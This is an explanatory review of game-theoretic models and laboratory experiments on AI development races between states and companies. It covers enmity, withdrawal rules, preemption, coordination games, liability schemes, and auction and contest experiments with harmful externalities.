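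The risk rises because each state now gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions but still loses just as much speed by taking them. States therefore free ride on each other's precautions, much as worried bidders in an auction free ride on each other's efforts to block a rival. Staying ahead for safety's sake is also harder to justify, because winning no longer prevents a reckless laggard from causing an accident.

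Emery-Xu and colleagues do not model the decision to enter the race. They point out that most states have never started a nuclear weapons programme, and that a model in which states choose how much to spend might explain why. States in their model also cannot choose to reveal their capabilities or to spy on each other.

### Unequal and extreme enmity

All three models give both rivals the same enmity and cap it at 1. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax the assumption of equal enmity indirectly, by letting states differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. They suggest, based on evidence about casualties in war, that democracies may mind disasters more than autocracies do. When their model assumes this difference, a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

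Enmity can also exist without hatred. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that it depends on how much power the technology would give the winner, so even bitter rivals should have low enmity in a race to build a slightly better fighter jet. They suggest that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb during the Second World War if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany.

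A team with an enmity above 1 would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe success. Armstrong and colleagues mention this possibility but do not analyze it. Their formula for the no-information case still applies, and for two teams with μ = 1, raising enmity from 1 to 2 would raise the risk from 50 to 75 percent. With public information, raising enmity above 1 would not change the risk, because at an enmity of 1 the laggard is already willing to drop every precaution and the leader has already reduced its safety level to equal its lead.

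Such extreme enmity is probably rare. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models a race in which defeat by a rival is as bad as a catastrophe, but calls this unrealistic because states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. A much lower enmity is enough to make a race dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. An official who would accept a 20 percent risk to prevent a rival's certain and safe success has an enmity of only about 0.2.

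Enmity also falls as the expected disaster gets worse. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give a state 1 for a safe win, 1 − W for a rival's safe win and −C for a disaster, and they present the possibility that C exceeds 1 as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues. But adding C to every payoff and dividing by 1 + C changes no decision, and it turns these payoffs into the original ones with

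e = W/(1 + C).

If W is 1, losing the race is worth nothing, and disaster costs of 1, 4 and 99 correspond to enmities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01. A state that gets nothing from its rival's victory can therefore still have very low enmity if it thinks a disaster would be far worse than losing.

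## When fear of a rival outweighs fear of disaster

In one race described earlier, the leader was 0.2 ahead of a laggard with an enmity of 1 and could win only by accepting an 80 percent risk of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the leader takes that risk. A leader that cares about safety should first ask whether it would be better off letting the rival win.

### A rule for withdrawing

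Let s be the highest safety level at which the leader can still win, r the safety level that the rival would choose if left alone, and e the leader's own enmity. With the payoffs that Armstrong and colleagues use, staying in the race is worth s, and withdrawing is worth r × (1 − e). The leader should withdraw if

r × (1 − e) > s.

This rule is an illustration that extends their model, not a result from the literature. In the race above, s is 0.2, the lead divided by the laggard's enmity. The better choice then depends on the rival:

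| Rival | r | e | Value of withdrawing | Value of staying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and moderately hostile | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Withdraw |
| Careful but very hostile | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Stay |
| Friendly but reckless | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Stay |

Against the reckless rival, the leader cuts the risk of disaster from 90 to 80 percent by staying in the race, which is good for everyone. Against the very hostile rival, staying raises the risk from zero to 80 percent. The leader accepts this because it sees little value in the rival's safe success, but a bystander who would be content with either winner would want the leader to withdraw. Fear of a reckless rival can therefore justify staying to people outside the race, while fear of a hostile rival can justify it only to those who share that fear.

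The rule can also give the enmity below which the leader should withdraw, which is 1 − s/r.

| Rival's safety level if left alone | Leader can win with s = 0.2 | Leader can win with s = 0.5 | Leader can win with s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | Never withdraw | Never withdraw |

The case for leaving is strongest when the race has become very dangerous but the rival would be careful on its own. If competition has pushed the leader to accept a 95 percent risk of disaster, and the rival alone would accept only 5 percent, the leader should withdraw unless its enmity is above about 0.95.

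The hardest number to judge is r, because a leader sees how its rival behaves during the race, and some of the rival's haste is a response to the leader. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with no competitors has no reason to skip precautions, so r would be 1. In practice, r could be lower because the rival is less skilled or underestimates the danger.

The second team's safety level could also be lower because a third team is close behind. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.65, and both laggards have an enmity of 1. The leader can win with a safety level of 0.2. If the leader withdrew, the second team would have a lead of only 0.05 and could win only with a safety level of 0.05. Withdrawing would make a disaster more likely, even though the second team might have been perfectly careful without a third team behind it.

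### Why the rival must believe it

Suppose the leader has an enmity of 0.5 and announces that it is withdrawing, but keeps its staff and computers. If the rival believed the announcement and took full precautions, the leader could return, take full precautions too, and still win because it is 0.2 ahead, getting 1 instead of 0.5. A rival that foresees this will keep skimping on safety. If its safety level stays at 0.1, withdrawing gives the leader only 0.05, less than it would have got by staying.

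As in the auctions, a withdrawal therefore has to be visible and hard to reverse. An AI developer could merge its project into its rival's, or give up the computing power it would need to return. Slowing down temporarily does not have the same effect if the rival expects the leader to speed up again.

Even if both sides can make binding commitments to leave the race, each would rather the other left. If both have an enmity of 0.5 and would be careful alone, the one that leaves gets 0.5 and the one that stays gets 1. Like the two worried bidders in the auction, each may hold out in the hope that the other will leave, and the race goes on in the meantime.

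The rule also assumes that somebody will win soon. If neither side had to build the technology yet, both might prefer to wait, and the leader would not have to choose between a dangerous victory and defeat. Researchers disagree about whether such a pause could last.

### When the cost of disaster cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a disaster does nothing to restrain the participants if it would hurt them all equally. Tan's model has two rivals, each deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work that people do. The system is worth V to whoever deploys it first, and deployment costs I. With probability s the system is safe. Otherwise each side suffers damage D, whoever deployed it. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

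- deploying first: s × V − (1 − s) × D − I
- letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − s) × D

The difference is s × V − I, which does not contain D.

Suppose s is 0.5, V is 10, I is 1 and D is 20. Deploying first is worth 5 − 10 − 1 = −6, and following is worth −10, so each side prefers to go first. If D doubles to 40, the payoffs fall to −16 and −20, so going first is still better by 4. With either value of D, each side will try to deploy first whenever V is above 2. Without a rival, deploying would be worthwhile only if V were above 22 when D is 20, or above 42 when D is 40. Tan calls the range of V between 2 and this higher threshold the "suicide region", which widens as the potential disaster gets worse.

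In the payoff table at the start, the stand-alone incentive is −6 and the harm from the rival's deployment is 10, so the preemption incentive, which is their sum, is 4. A larger D lowers the stand-alone incentive and raises the harm by the same amount, so the preemption incentive stays the same.

This is correct if the rival is certain to deploy. Suppose instead that if the leader holds back, the rival deploys with probability q, and otherwise nobody does. Deploying is then better than waiting only if −6 + 10q is positive, which requires q to be above 60 percent. If D is 40, q must be above 80 percent, and if D is 400, above 98 percent. A worse disaster therefore does discourage deployment, unless the leader is almost sure that the rival would deploy anyway.

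Tan's result also requires both sides to be equally safe. If they are not, the comparison again includes D, multiplied by the difference between the two safety levels. Suppose the leader believes its own system has a safety level of 0.6 and its rival's has a level of 0.5. With D at 20, this adds 2 to the value of going first, an amount Tan calls the saviour premium. The leader would then deploy even a system worth nothing to it, just to stop the rival from deploying a more dangerous one. The premium grows with D, so the participants who worry most about disaster may have the strongest reason to hurry.

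A saviour premium is good for everyone if the leader is safer. If each side wrongly thinks it is the safer one, both hurry and neither makes the world safer. If the rival is safer, or would deploy later after more safety research, the same formula gives the leader a reason to wait. With the two safety levels reversed, the leader should go first only if V is above 6 when D is 20, or above 10 when D is 40.

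### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think restraint is hopeless often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, both sides would prefer that neither went ahead, but each does better by going ahead whatever the other does, so an agreement to hold back will not last unless someone enforces it.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show that the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the shared danger is small enough. In their model, two countries choose simultaneously between a normal programme and an accelerated one with fewer precautions. One will develop AGI and get a payoff of A, and the other will get B. If either accelerates, the added danger lowers both payoffs by c.

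Suppose A is 10, B is 2, and a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50 to 75 percent. Each country's expected payoffs are then:

| Shared cost | Country's own choice | Rival stays at the normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal pace | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | Accelerate | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | Normal pace | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | Accelerate | 5 | 3 |

When c is 1, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 3, accelerating is better only if the rival accelerates, so mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both Nash equilibria. Economists call this a coordination game, because both countries want the same outcome but neither can reach it alone. The game becomes a coordination game when c exceeds 2, the expected gain from accelerating alone.

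Tan's cancellation occurs in the last column. If the rival accelerates, accelerating too is worth 2 more than holding back, whatever c is. Tan replies to Abraham and colleagues that their model describes countries that have not yet begun to race, and that a country already in a race should take its rival's acceleration as given. But this assumes that the rival will keep accelerating whatever the other country does, which does not follow from the disaster being shared. The rival may slow down if it sees the other country do so.

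How much a country must trust its rival depends on the size of the disaster. In the example, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival also holds back is at least

expected gain from accelerating ÷ shared cost,

which is 67 percent when c is 3 and 10 percent when c is 20. The same calculation fits Tan's example, where the gain is 4 and the expected damage is 10. The leader should wait if there is at least a 40 percent chance that the rival will wait too.

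Profits earned during the race can make restraint harder. Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn money from lesser advances until then. Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and a country earns 0.5 more per round by accelerating alone than by joining in restraint. If each country has to choose one pace for the whole race, restraint is stable only when c is above 6.5, instead of 2. If careful development were more profitable, restraint could be stable even when c was below 2.

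The model treats one reckless programme as just as dangerous as two. If a second programme added to the danger, the shared cost would no longer cancel out of a country's decision, even if its rival was sure to accelerate. In the example, if a country's own acceleration would raise the shared cost by more than 2, it should hold back whatever its rival does.

A 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, disputes the claim that restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is well above 50 percent. It compares racing with a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. Let W be the value of winning safely, D the damage from a disaster and p the chance that the winner causes one. If the rival is not building, a country gains by building only if (1 − p) × W is greater than p × D, that is, if p is below W/(W + D). That threshold is 50 percent if a disaster is as bad as winning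 is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the race is a coordination game.

How bad it would be to lose to the rival does not affect this threshold, as the essay points out, but it does affect how much the two sides need to trust each other. Suppose p is 20 percent and a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is exactly as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back if it thinks the rival is at least 44 percent likely to do so. If losing is three times as bad, that minimum rises to 62 percent. Fear of a rival therefore cannot turn this race into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can still prevent an agreement when neither side can check what the other is doing.

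Katzke and Futerman (2025) also describe the race as a dilemma of trust and question the value of winning. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. They argue that under these assumptions, a race raises the risk of great-power war, of losing control of the technology and of undermining liberal democracy. A state that expects a decisive defeat has a reason to attack before its rival wins. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, likewise argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish participant, however hard everyone seems to be racing.

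### Easing off while the rival keeps racing

A leader may also be able to take more precautions without leaving the race or waiting for an agreement. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state either races, with a 15 percent risk of disaster if it wins, or pauses, which carries no such risk. A state that pauses is slower but can still win, because luck affects the outcome, so "pausing" is closer to developing with full precautions than to stopping.

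Their formulas give how harmful a disaster must be, in multiples of the value of a safe win, before a state should pause. Except where the table shows otherwise, losing the race is worth nothing and luck plays a fairly small part.

| State's position | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Level, and losing is worth 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
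| Level, with twice as much uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Ahead by 0.2 | Always | 1.4 |
| Behind by 0.2 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

If two evenly matched states rate the harm from a disaster at 5, each will pause only if the other does, so they are in a coordination game. If they rate it at 10, each will pause whatever the other does. In this model, the harm from a disaster affects a state's choice even when its rival is certain to race, because a careful state sometimes wins and so prevents the rival's dangerous attempt.

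If disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good, a leader ahead by 0.2 does better by pausing than by racing, even though the laggard will race. The leader still wins 62 percent of the time, and the risk of disaster falls from 15 to about 6 percent. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion" because the laggard takes advantage of the leader's caution. If the lead were smaller or luck mattered less, pausing would reduce the leader's chance of winning by more and might not be worthwhile.

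These thresholds depend on how governments see the danger. Roussel and colleagues cite public statements by experts, opinion polls and new safety institutes as signs that concern is growing, but this evidence does not show whether any government considers disaster 1, 5 or 10 times as bad as winning is good. In the model, each state also chooses only once, so a leader cannot pause at first and then speed up if the laggard gets close.

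*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the most advanced system is ahead of it, so only a pause by the leader lowers the risk. The paper compares constant racing with a pattern it calls pacing, in which a leader that is not too far ahead of safety research holds back, the laggard catches up, and both then advance only as fast as safety research does. If the danger is low, constant racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. At intermediate levels both patterns are equilibria, and at high levels only pacing is. In one of the intermediate examples, a leader that slows down for a rival that will race regardless gets 0.3396 per unit of its current profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing. At a high enough level of danger, the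 leader would do better by slowing down, even against such a rival.

Their model also implies, surprisingly, that pacing becomes possible at a lower level of danger when each firm's progress does more harm to the other's profits. Firms that race side by side then cancel out more of each other's gains, so racing together is worth less to them. This result assumes that the risk is the same however far the leading system is ahead of safety research. Constant racing also remains an equilibrium over the same range as before, so the firms still have to coordinate on the better equilibrium.

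### What one company's restraint achieves

Restraint by one company achieves less when several others are racing. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan models three companies during a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its systems more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, but a disaster at any company ruins all three, and arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize.

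| | Length of takeoff | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| The companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace that is best for the three together | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may delay arrival by 12 months at most | 30 months | 47% |

Gan takes the assumptions of 18 months and 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The other figures follow from the model and are illustrations, not forecasts. When Gan instead assumes a 25 percent risk for the race, the common rule lowers that risk to about 4 percent.

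Gan explains the difference in speed by asking how much an extra month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a company will accept it. Under the common rule, the month must lower the hazard by 0.25 percentage points to make up for the later rewards. A racing company requires 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 is for the later rewards, 0.5 arises because the company ignores the harm it might do to the other two companies, and 7.5 comes from its fear of losing the prize.

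If only one company slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would reduce the share of computing power they devote to capabilities only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk of disaster would fall from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule achieves. Gan's formulas imply that the slower company's chance of winning the prize would fall from a third to about 1 percent, and its expected payoff would fall by about a fifth.

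Slowing down somewhat hurts a company far less than giving up the race, as in the lottery contest. If one company cut its share from 50 to 10 percent, the risk would fall to 68 percent. The company would still have about a 19 percent chance of winning the prize, and its expected payoff would hardly change. Gan counts only the companies' own losses from a disaster, so a leader that also cared about everyone else would have reason to slow down further.

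A promise by all three to follow the common pace would not hold without enforcement, because each would gain by speeding up again. An agreement that covers only safety audits, such as the White House accord of September 2026, leaves that incentive in place. Gan finds that companies would voluntarily slow to the common pace if they all published their discoveries immediately, because none could then get ahead. In practice, companies would probably keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use whatever the companies published.

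In Gan's model, going from two companies to four shortens the race from about 28 months to under 15 and raises the risk from 53 to 81 percent. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value, much as in Tan's suicide region. In smaller markets, firms can expect to gain from achieving it. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk of disaster depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public project can each make some races safer but may not help in others.

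### Changing the payoffs

Tan proposes two ways to make the participants hold back when they cannot trust each other. One is to require a developer to deposit money before deployment, which it forfeits if it deploys a system that has not passed an independent safety check. Only the developer that deploys would pay, so this cost would not cancel out. In the earlier example, where D is 20, deployment is good for the two sides together only if V is above 42. Tan calculates that a liability of 40, twice D, would stop either side from deploying when V is below 42.

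That formula charges the developer only if a disaster follows, although Tan describes a deposit that the developer would lose for any uncertified deployment. If it lost the deposit in every such case, 20 would be enough in the example. Either sum would be impossibly large for a disaster that threatened everyone, as Tan acknowledges. A smaller sum would still help, since a liability of 5 under Tan's formula would raise the value at which each side deploys from 2 to 7. But a government that feared losing its independence might still forfeit the money, and it is not clear who could make it post the deposit.

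Tan's other proposal is to give the loser a share of the prize. If the loser received half, neither side would gain anything by going first. In the example, a share of about 48 percent is enough to prevent deployment that is bad for the two sides combined. Sharing the prize reduces the harm from a rival's victory, so it works best against the fear of lost profit. It does less for a participant that fears what a hostile rival would do with its power, unless the agreement also limits that power.

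Monitoring could make either arrangement easier to enforce, but Tan expects its effect to change during the race. As long as monitoring shows that the rival is years from being able to deploy, the leader can safely take its time. Near the end, a laggard that sees the leader about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. Emery-Xu and colleagues also concluded that openness is more useful early than late.

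Fudenberg and Koh give a reason to want openness at every stage once the firms are holding back, which is that a firm able to hide its newest systems for a while can build a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing breaks down if systems can stay hidden for too long. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as those from the research organisation METR, could shorten this delay. Openness about whether each side is keeping its word therefore helps to prevent a close race, although revealing who is ahead can make such a race more dangerous.

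The models also make different predictions about the effects of a warning shot, a serious accident that stops short of catastrophe. Tan expects it to make little difference by itself, because it would only raise the participants' estimates of D. If each side thought it was the safer one, the accident would even make both race faster. In the models of Abraham and colleagues and of Roussel and colleagues, a higher estimate of the damage could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game and reduce the trust needed for restraint. A warning shot is therefore most likely to slow the race if each side can see that the accident has frightened the other.

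## Laboratory experiments

The models so far assume that participants know how much a rival's victory would harm them and choose their best response to it. Economists test assumptions like these by paying volunteers according to how well they do in a simplified auction or race. The experimenter sets the harm from each rival's victory as a known sum of money. The sums are small and the rivals are anonymous, so these experiments are better at showing how people respond to a change in incentives than at predicting what a company or government would do.

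### One feared bidder and two worried ones

Hu, Kagel and colleagues (2013), in *Theoretical and Experimental Analysis of Auctions with Negative Externalities*, ran auctions with 120 undergraduates in Chengdu, China. Ninety of them bid in groups of three, each with one feared bidder and two worried ones. Half of these groups used an open auction and half a sealed one. For comparison, the other thirty students bid in a sealed auction where no bidder's win harmed the others.

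Each session had 25 paid rounds. In every round, each bidder had a private value, equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 100. If the feared bidder won, the two worried bidders lost 70 each, but a win by either of them harmed nobody. The results below come from the last 12 rounds, when the participants had some experience.

The theory predicts that worried bidders in the open auction will try to free ride at first. While all three bidders are in, a worried bidder with a value of 50 or less should leave at once, and one with a value of 80 should leave at a price of 60. Once one worried bidder leaves, the other knows it is alone against the feared bidder and should stay until the price reaches 100 or its value plus 70, whichever is lower.

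Participants followed the second part of the predicted strategy much more closely than the first. Worried bidders with values of 50 or less left before the price started rising only 35 percent of the time, and 8 of the 30 never did so. Their estimated chance of leaving then rose from 9 percent at a value of 50 to 68 percent at a value of 0. But worried bidders who were alone against the feared one usually won or stayed to the predicted limit. Even the partial free riding may be exaggerated. When both worried bidders tried to leave at the start, Hu and colleagues held a small extra auction for the right to leave, which may have suggested to participants that leaving was worth paying for.

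In the sealed auction, the highest bidder won and paid its own bid. A worried bidder could not see whether the other one was blocking, so it had more reason to bid high itself. The theory predicts that it will bid more than a feared bidder with the same value. The feared bidder should in turn bid more than it would if nobody feared it, because it faces stronger competition. The equations that Hu and colleagues fitted to the data give roughly these average bids:

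| Value of the object | Worried bidder | Feared bidder | Bidder in the auction without harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46 | 17 | 17 |
| 50 | 62 | 47 | 44 |
| 80 | 78 | 73 | 67 |

Fear of a rival winning had its largest effect on bidders who placed little value on the object. A bidder with this fear who valued the object at 20 typically bid more than 40.

The two formats compare as follows:

| | Open auction | Prediction | Sealed auction | Prediction |
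|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feared bidder wins | 9% | 1% | 20% | 18% |
| Bidder with the highest willingness to pay wins | 77% | 100% | 66% | 86% |
| Average price | 73 | 64 | 76 | 68 |

As the theory of open and sealed bidding suggests, the feared bidder won about twice as often in the sealed auction as in the open one. With only three sessions of each format, this difference narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.052). The difference in the second row, which Hu and colleagues use to measure efficiency, is clearer. The difference in price could easily be due to chance.

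The efficiency measure adds the harm of 70 to each worried bidder's value, so it counts the harm to only one bidder at a time. When the feared bidder won, the other two lost 140 between them, while the object was worth at most 100 to the winner. Blocking the feared bidder was therefore always better for the three bidders as a group.

The size of the harm seems to matter a great deal. In an earlier version of the experiment, the harm was only 20 and had very little effect on how people bid.

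### Harmful winners, helpful winners and private harms

*An Experimental Study of Auctions with Externalities* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared auctions in which one bidder's victory harmed the other two with auctions in which it helped them. The experiment included first-price and second-price auctions, and everyone knew all the payoffs.

Each of the other two bidders might free ride on the other's effort to prevent a harmful victory, as in the earlier auctions with two worried bidders. A helpful victory required both of them to hold back, and holding back alone was pointless, so they might fail to coordinate.

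Coordination failure was more common in the helpful case than free riding was in the harmful case. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that people respond more strongly to harm than to help. When the auction had inefficient equilibria, coordination failed more often but free riding was rarer. These results fit the finding from Chengdu that worried bidders often block a rival when they could have left the blocking to someone else. The results also suggest that several participants may find it harder to stand aside for a trusted participant than to stop a feared one.

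In both of these experiments, participants knew how large the harm was. In *Allocation, externalities, and the fair division approach* (Weiland, 2008), an experiment from Jena, Germany, only the person who would suffer a harm knew its size. A group owned an object together and had to give it to one member, who would profit from it while the others suffered. Weiland compares this to neighbouring towns deciding which of them will host a polluting factory.

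The winner had to pay the others, and Weiland tried four ways of setting the payment. In two, each participant stated how much they valued the object and how much they would be harmed if someone else got it. The object went to the person whose stated value exceeded the others' stated harms by the most, so people could reduce their rivals' chances by exaggerating their own harm. In the other two, each participant stated only the total gain they expected for the group if they got the object. Under the first-price rule, a winner in a group of three who stated a gain of 60 paid 20 to each of the others.

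Participants misreported strategically, but this reduced efficiency only slightly. The method that asked for a single number and used the first-price rule did best. The small loss in efficiency is mildly encouraging for side payments between rivals, since it suggests an agreement can work even if people exaggerate their fears. However, the harm to each loser was the same whoever won, so no participant had a reason to block a particular rival.

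### Contests on a network of rivals

When losers also pay, each additional feared rival should raise spending. Boosey and Brown, in *Network-Dependent Externalities in Contests*, study lottery contests in which a victory affects only the players linked to the winner. Suppose each of n players values the prize at v, has links to k rivals and loses h if one of them wins. If everyone spends x, an extra unit of spending raises a player's own chance of winning by (n − 1)/(n²x) and lowers each rival's chance by 1/(n²x). In equilibrium, the extra unit must bring in exactly one unit, which gives

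x = ((n − 1) × v + k × h)/n².

Each feared rival therefore adds h/n² to what every player spends.

Boosey and Brown tested the model in *Contests with network-based externalities* by putting 330 students at Florida State University into groups of six. The prize was 500 tokens, and each player could spend up to 800 per round. In the harmful condition, a loser linked to the winner lost 400 tokens. In the helpful condition, a linked loser gained 400, and in the neutral condition the links had no effect.

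There were four networks. In the first, every player was linked to every other player. In the second, the players formed a circle, and each was linked only to their two neighbours. The third was a star, with one central player linked to five outer players, who were not linked to each other. The fourth had two central players who were linked to each other, and each was also linked to two outer players of their own. The table gives the average spending per round.

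| Network and position | Rivals who can harm the player | Neutral: predicted | Neutral: observed | Harmful: predicted | Harmful: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked | 5 | 69 | 123 | 125 | 180 |
| Circle | 2 | 69 | 115 | 92 | 169 |
| Star, centre | 5 | 69 | 161 | 207 | 256 |
| Star, outer | 1 | 69 | 143 | 74 | 179 |
| Two centres, centre | 3 | 69 | 125 | 158 | 213 |
| Two centres, outer | 1 | 69 | 137 | 61 | 168 |

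People spent much more than predicted even in the neutral condition, which is a common result in contest experiments. Harm raised average spending further in every position. But the number of feared rivals sometimes mattered less than predicted. Players in the network where everyone was linked to everyone else spent only 11 tokens more than players in the circle, although the model predicts a difference of 33.

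Each outer player had only one rival to fear. In the network with two centres, the model predicts that outer players will spend slightly less under the harmful condition, because the centres spend so much that competing with them is barely worthwhile. Instead, they spent 31 tokens more. Outer players in the star also spent more under the harmful condition, though the increase was not statistically significant in the last six rounds. If every star group had spent the average amounts, the feared centre would have won 22 percent of the time, compared with the predicted 36 percent.

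Boosey and Brown suggest that the outer players were partly protecting one another. A victory by the centre of the star cost the other five players 2,000 tokens in total, whereas a victory by an outer player cost the centre 400 and the others nothing. Participants who think this way spend more to protect the others instead of free riding on their spending. But the experiment did not test this explanation, and some participants simply liked to win. In a final contest with a prize of zero, 22 percent of participants still spent something. Those who spent more than 100 tokens in that contest had spent 346 on average in the first neutral rounds, compared with 175 for those who spent nothing.

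Results from the helpful condition are mixed on whether people respond more strongly to harm than to help. In the circle, harm raised spending by 54 tokens and help lowered it by only 12, although the model predicts a change of 22 in each case. Spending in the helpful circle fell, however, as participants gained experience. When everyone was linked to everyone else, help lowered spending by 70 tokens, more than harm raised it.

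Luck matters less in an all-pay auction. In *All-pay auctions with identity-dependent externalities*, Klose ran experiments with three identical players in which either everyone paid or only the winner did. In the all-pay auctions, experienced players bid close to the predicted average when a victory helped the losers, but well above it when a victory harmed them. They also bid too much when a victory had no effect on the losers, so fear cannot be the only cause of overbidding. In theory, bids should spread over a continuous range, but they clustered around two levels. Klose finds that loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain, explains this pattern well.

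### A race with a safety choice

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han let participants gain speed by taking fewer precautions, which the participants described above could not do. They recruited 338 people online to play companies racing in pairs to develop a technology. In each round, both companies chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe development by 1.5. Choosing Unsafe also earned a company 1.4 more points in that round, whatever its rival did.

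The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied companies split the prize. A company that won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

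A company could win this race by taking only a small risk. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, the average length, and its rival always chooses Safe. The company can then win by choosing Unsafe just once. If the maximum risk is 90 percent, its chance of a setback is only 10 percent.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected a higher maximum risk to make people choose Safe more often, and they expected people's general attitudes to risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers added the 10 percent version later.

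They then explored the data for other patterns, using 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. The clearest pattern was that participants tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. For a participant who had just chosen Safe and was level with the rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both companies had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect is barely significant when the analysis accounts for each participant's first choice (p = 0.048) and not significant when it does not (p = 0.113). For participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates suggest the opposite, that leaders were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

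These results are exploratory and need to be confirmed in a new experiment, because a search through many possible patterns can turn up some by chance. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that each choice depends on the whole history of the race, so their analysis does not show that one company's Unsafe choice causes the next. If rivals do copy each other, though, some of a laggard's haste is a response to the leader, and the rule for withdrawing has to allow for that. The experiment cannot measure how much of the haste is a response, because every participant had a rival.

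Nobody in this race had a reason to fear a particular winner. A loser missed out on the prize but suffered no harm from the rival's victory, so h in the payoff table was 0. A rival's Unsafe choice reduced the other company's payoff by 0.4 points in that round, regardless of who went on to win. A setback hurt only the company that had taken the risk, so there was no shared catastrophe. The rival was therefore neither hostile nor reckless in the sense that matters for AI. People who took risks when behind may have wanted the prize, copied their rival or disliked losing, but they were not trying to prevent a harmful victory.

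### Telling spite from fear

People may also bid against a rival out of spite, which can look just like fear. In the Chengdu experiment, neither of the other bidders could harm the feared bidder by winning. Yet when the feared bidder was the last to drop out of the open auction, leaving a worried bidder to win, it dropped out at a price above its own value 69 percent of the time.

Suppose the last two bidders are a feared bidder who values the object at 40 and a worried bidder who values it at 50. The feared bidder can expect the worried bidder to stay in well beyond 50, so it can push the price up to 70 with little risk of winning. The worried bidder then pays 30 more than if the feared bidder had dropped out at 40. Hu and colleagues attribute this behaviour to spite. It was probably not a beginner's mistake, because it became more common in later rounds. Someone who saw only the bids might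 conclude that these feared bidders were afraid of losing.

In *An Externality-Robust Auction*, Bartling and Netzer (2014) tried to measure spite directly. In Zurich, 272 participants bid in two-bidder auctions where a rival's victory harmed nobody. Without such harm, a bidder who cares only about money does best in a second-price auction by bidding exactly what the object is worth to them. Some participants bid against another person and others against a computer that repeated bids people had made earlier.

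Bartling and Netzer also designed an auction in which spite has no effect. The winner pays its own bid, and each bidder receives a bonus that depends only on its own bid. A bidder who values the object at 80 and bids 80 gets a bonus of 31.6. If it wins, it pays exactly what the object is worth to it, so it gains 31.6 whether it wins or loses. A spiteful rival therefore cannot hurt it by bidding more.

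| Auction | Opponent | Average bid minus value |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Person | 5.1 |
| Second-price | Computer | 1.9 |
| With bonus | Person | −0.4 |
| With bonus | Computer | 0.1 |

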